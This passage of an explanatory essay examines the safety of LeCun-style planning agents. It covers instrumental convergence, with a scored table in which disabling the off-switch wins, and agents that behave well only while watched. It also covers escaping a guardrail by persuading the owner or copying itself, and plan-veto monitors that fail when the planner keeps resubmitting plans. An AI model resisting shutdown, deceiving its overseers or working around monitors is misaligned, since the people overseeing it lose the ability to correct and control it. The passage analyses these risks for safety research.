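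Another reader proposed updating the world model slowly enough for its designers, and the parts of the agent that judge its states, to keep up. This would help keep the evaluations accurate, but the agent would adapt slowly to new surroundings. Byrnes sees some promise in penalising unfamiliar plans, an idea close to the remedy in *Correlated Proxies*, but he thinks the obvious versions would cripple the agent's ability to learn or do research.

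LeCun addresses this problem most directly in an interview reported by 鉅亨網, where he concedes that designers may get the cost function wrong and that the world model may be inaccurate. He says engineers can debug and verify such failures, unlike the errors of language models. Manyika raised a related difficulty in a conversation with LeCun about science rather than safety, saying that search needs an objective function and that people often don't know what it should be. LeCun replied that an agent can be curious, trying actions whose results it can't predict and correcting its model. This improves the agent's predictions but doesn't correct a faulty evaluator.

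Debugging has worked well for the agents that researchers have built so far. The designer of the tic-tac-toe program could look at the strange victories, prevent them and try again. Byrnes argues that debugging will stop working once a planner can foresee that people will correct it. Such a planner could behave well while people are watching, because it predicts that bad behaviour would get it switched off.

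### Why different goals favour the same means

The concern that a planner will resist shutdown doesn't depend on the planner's goal. Suppose a machine earns 1 point for each hour of useful work and plans 20 hours ahead. It predicts that its owner will switch it off after 8 hours. It could spend an hour disabling the switch, or 3 hours getting a second machine that would double its output.

| Plan | Score |
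|---|---|
| Work until the owner switches it off | 8 |
| Get a second machine, then work until shutdown | 10 |
| Disable the switch, then work | 19 |
| Disable the switch, get a second machine, then work | 32 |

The calculation is the same whether the work is delivering parcels, counting birds or designing solar cells. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals can make the same intermediate steps useful. Byrnes quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". The owner's decision doesn't have to be certain, because if the machine only works and doesn't get a second machine, disabling the switch serves its goal better whenever the chance of shutdown is above 1 in 12.

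The conclusion depends on the planning horizon. A machine that plans only 8 hours ahead would lose an hour by disabling the switch and gain nothing. The machine must also be able to reach the switch and predict what the switch does. The argument therefore applies mainly to capable planners with long-term goals.

A guardrail could subtract points from any plan that disables the switch. In this example, any penalty above 22 points would be enough. But the machine could also keep running by persuading its owner not to use the switch, or by starting a copy of itself elsewhere, and the guardrail would have to detect those plans too.

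Byrnes thinks some of the drives in LeCun's paper would make the problem worse. A robot that dislikes having a low battery has a reason to secure its own electricity supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. Removing this drive from the cost function wouldn't be enough, because a robot that wants to design a better solar cell has reason to take the same intermediate steps. He argues that treating the robot well wouldn't be enough either, because a robot without any built-in kindness would cooperate only while cooperation served its other goals.

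### Vetoing a plan by its predicted outcome

A planner predicts harm before it causes it, which gives people a chance to intervene. In the market example, the world model predicts the damage of 20 that the evaluator ignores. A separate monitor could read that prediction and stop the robot before it leaves the road. With a model-free learner, there may be no explicit prediction to read, and people may find out about the damage only after the stalls are broken.

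*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) proposes a version of this called "model lookahead", in which an agent's reward is based on the future states it anticipates rather than on its present one. The original reward function could then penalize a plan to replace it, a form of wireheading, before the agent carried out the plan.

The forum post *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* argues that LeCun's design is well suited to safety checks because the agent plans explicitly. People could look for catastrophic states in a plan before allowing it. Recognising a catastrophe is easier than writing a cost function that ranks every possible outcome correctly.

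The risk depends heavily on how the robot responds to a veto. Suppose 1,000 harmful plans score better than the best harmless one, and the monitor has an independent 1% chance of missing each harmful plan. If the robot submits only its top plan and stops when the monitor vetoes it, a harmful plan gets through 1% of the time. If it submits its next-best plan after each veto, a harmful plan gets through 99.996% of the time, even if the robot doesn't understand the monitor.

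LeCun's guardrail costs have the same weakness, because they are part of what the search minimises. The planner computes them for every candidate plan and favours plans with a low cost, even when that low cost is a mistake. If a monitor outside the search instead halts the agent when it detects a problem and leaves the decision to a human, the search is less likely to select plans that the monitor wrongly passes.

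This only works if the monitor can read the predicted states. In the robot planner V-JEPA 2-AC, a state is a long list of numbers, none of them labelled "damage". In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls LeCun's world models "opaque, uninterpretable" networks. He thinks a world model should store explicit facts about people, objects and causes, which would also make it easier to inspect.

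The forum post is more hopeful, saying that researchers could probably learn to decode the states. In the comments, its author argues that this would be much easier than finding out what a policy network is trying to do. Byrnes replied that the task looks extremely hard, though even harder in other designs. The post also raises the possibility that the parts would not stay separate. If designers train the whole system together, the world model might begin to make some of the decisions, and a monitor that read only its predictions could miss those decisions.

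A decoder can also be unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Researchers might train it on ordinary scenes, where it correctly reports broken objects and injured people, and then use it on the unusual futures that a wide search finds. A monitor can catch only what the planner predicts, so a plan will look safe if the harm comes after the planning horizon or involves something the world model leaves out.

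Checking plans also takes time. A robot that replans ten times a second makes 36,000 plans an hour, far more than a person could read, so most of the checking would have to be automatic. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that a predictor with no goals could improve the monitors that companies already use on untrusted agents. Such a predictor would have no reason to approve a harmful plan, but it could still make mistakes. If it had learned from the same data as the planner's world model, it might miss the same harm the world model missed.
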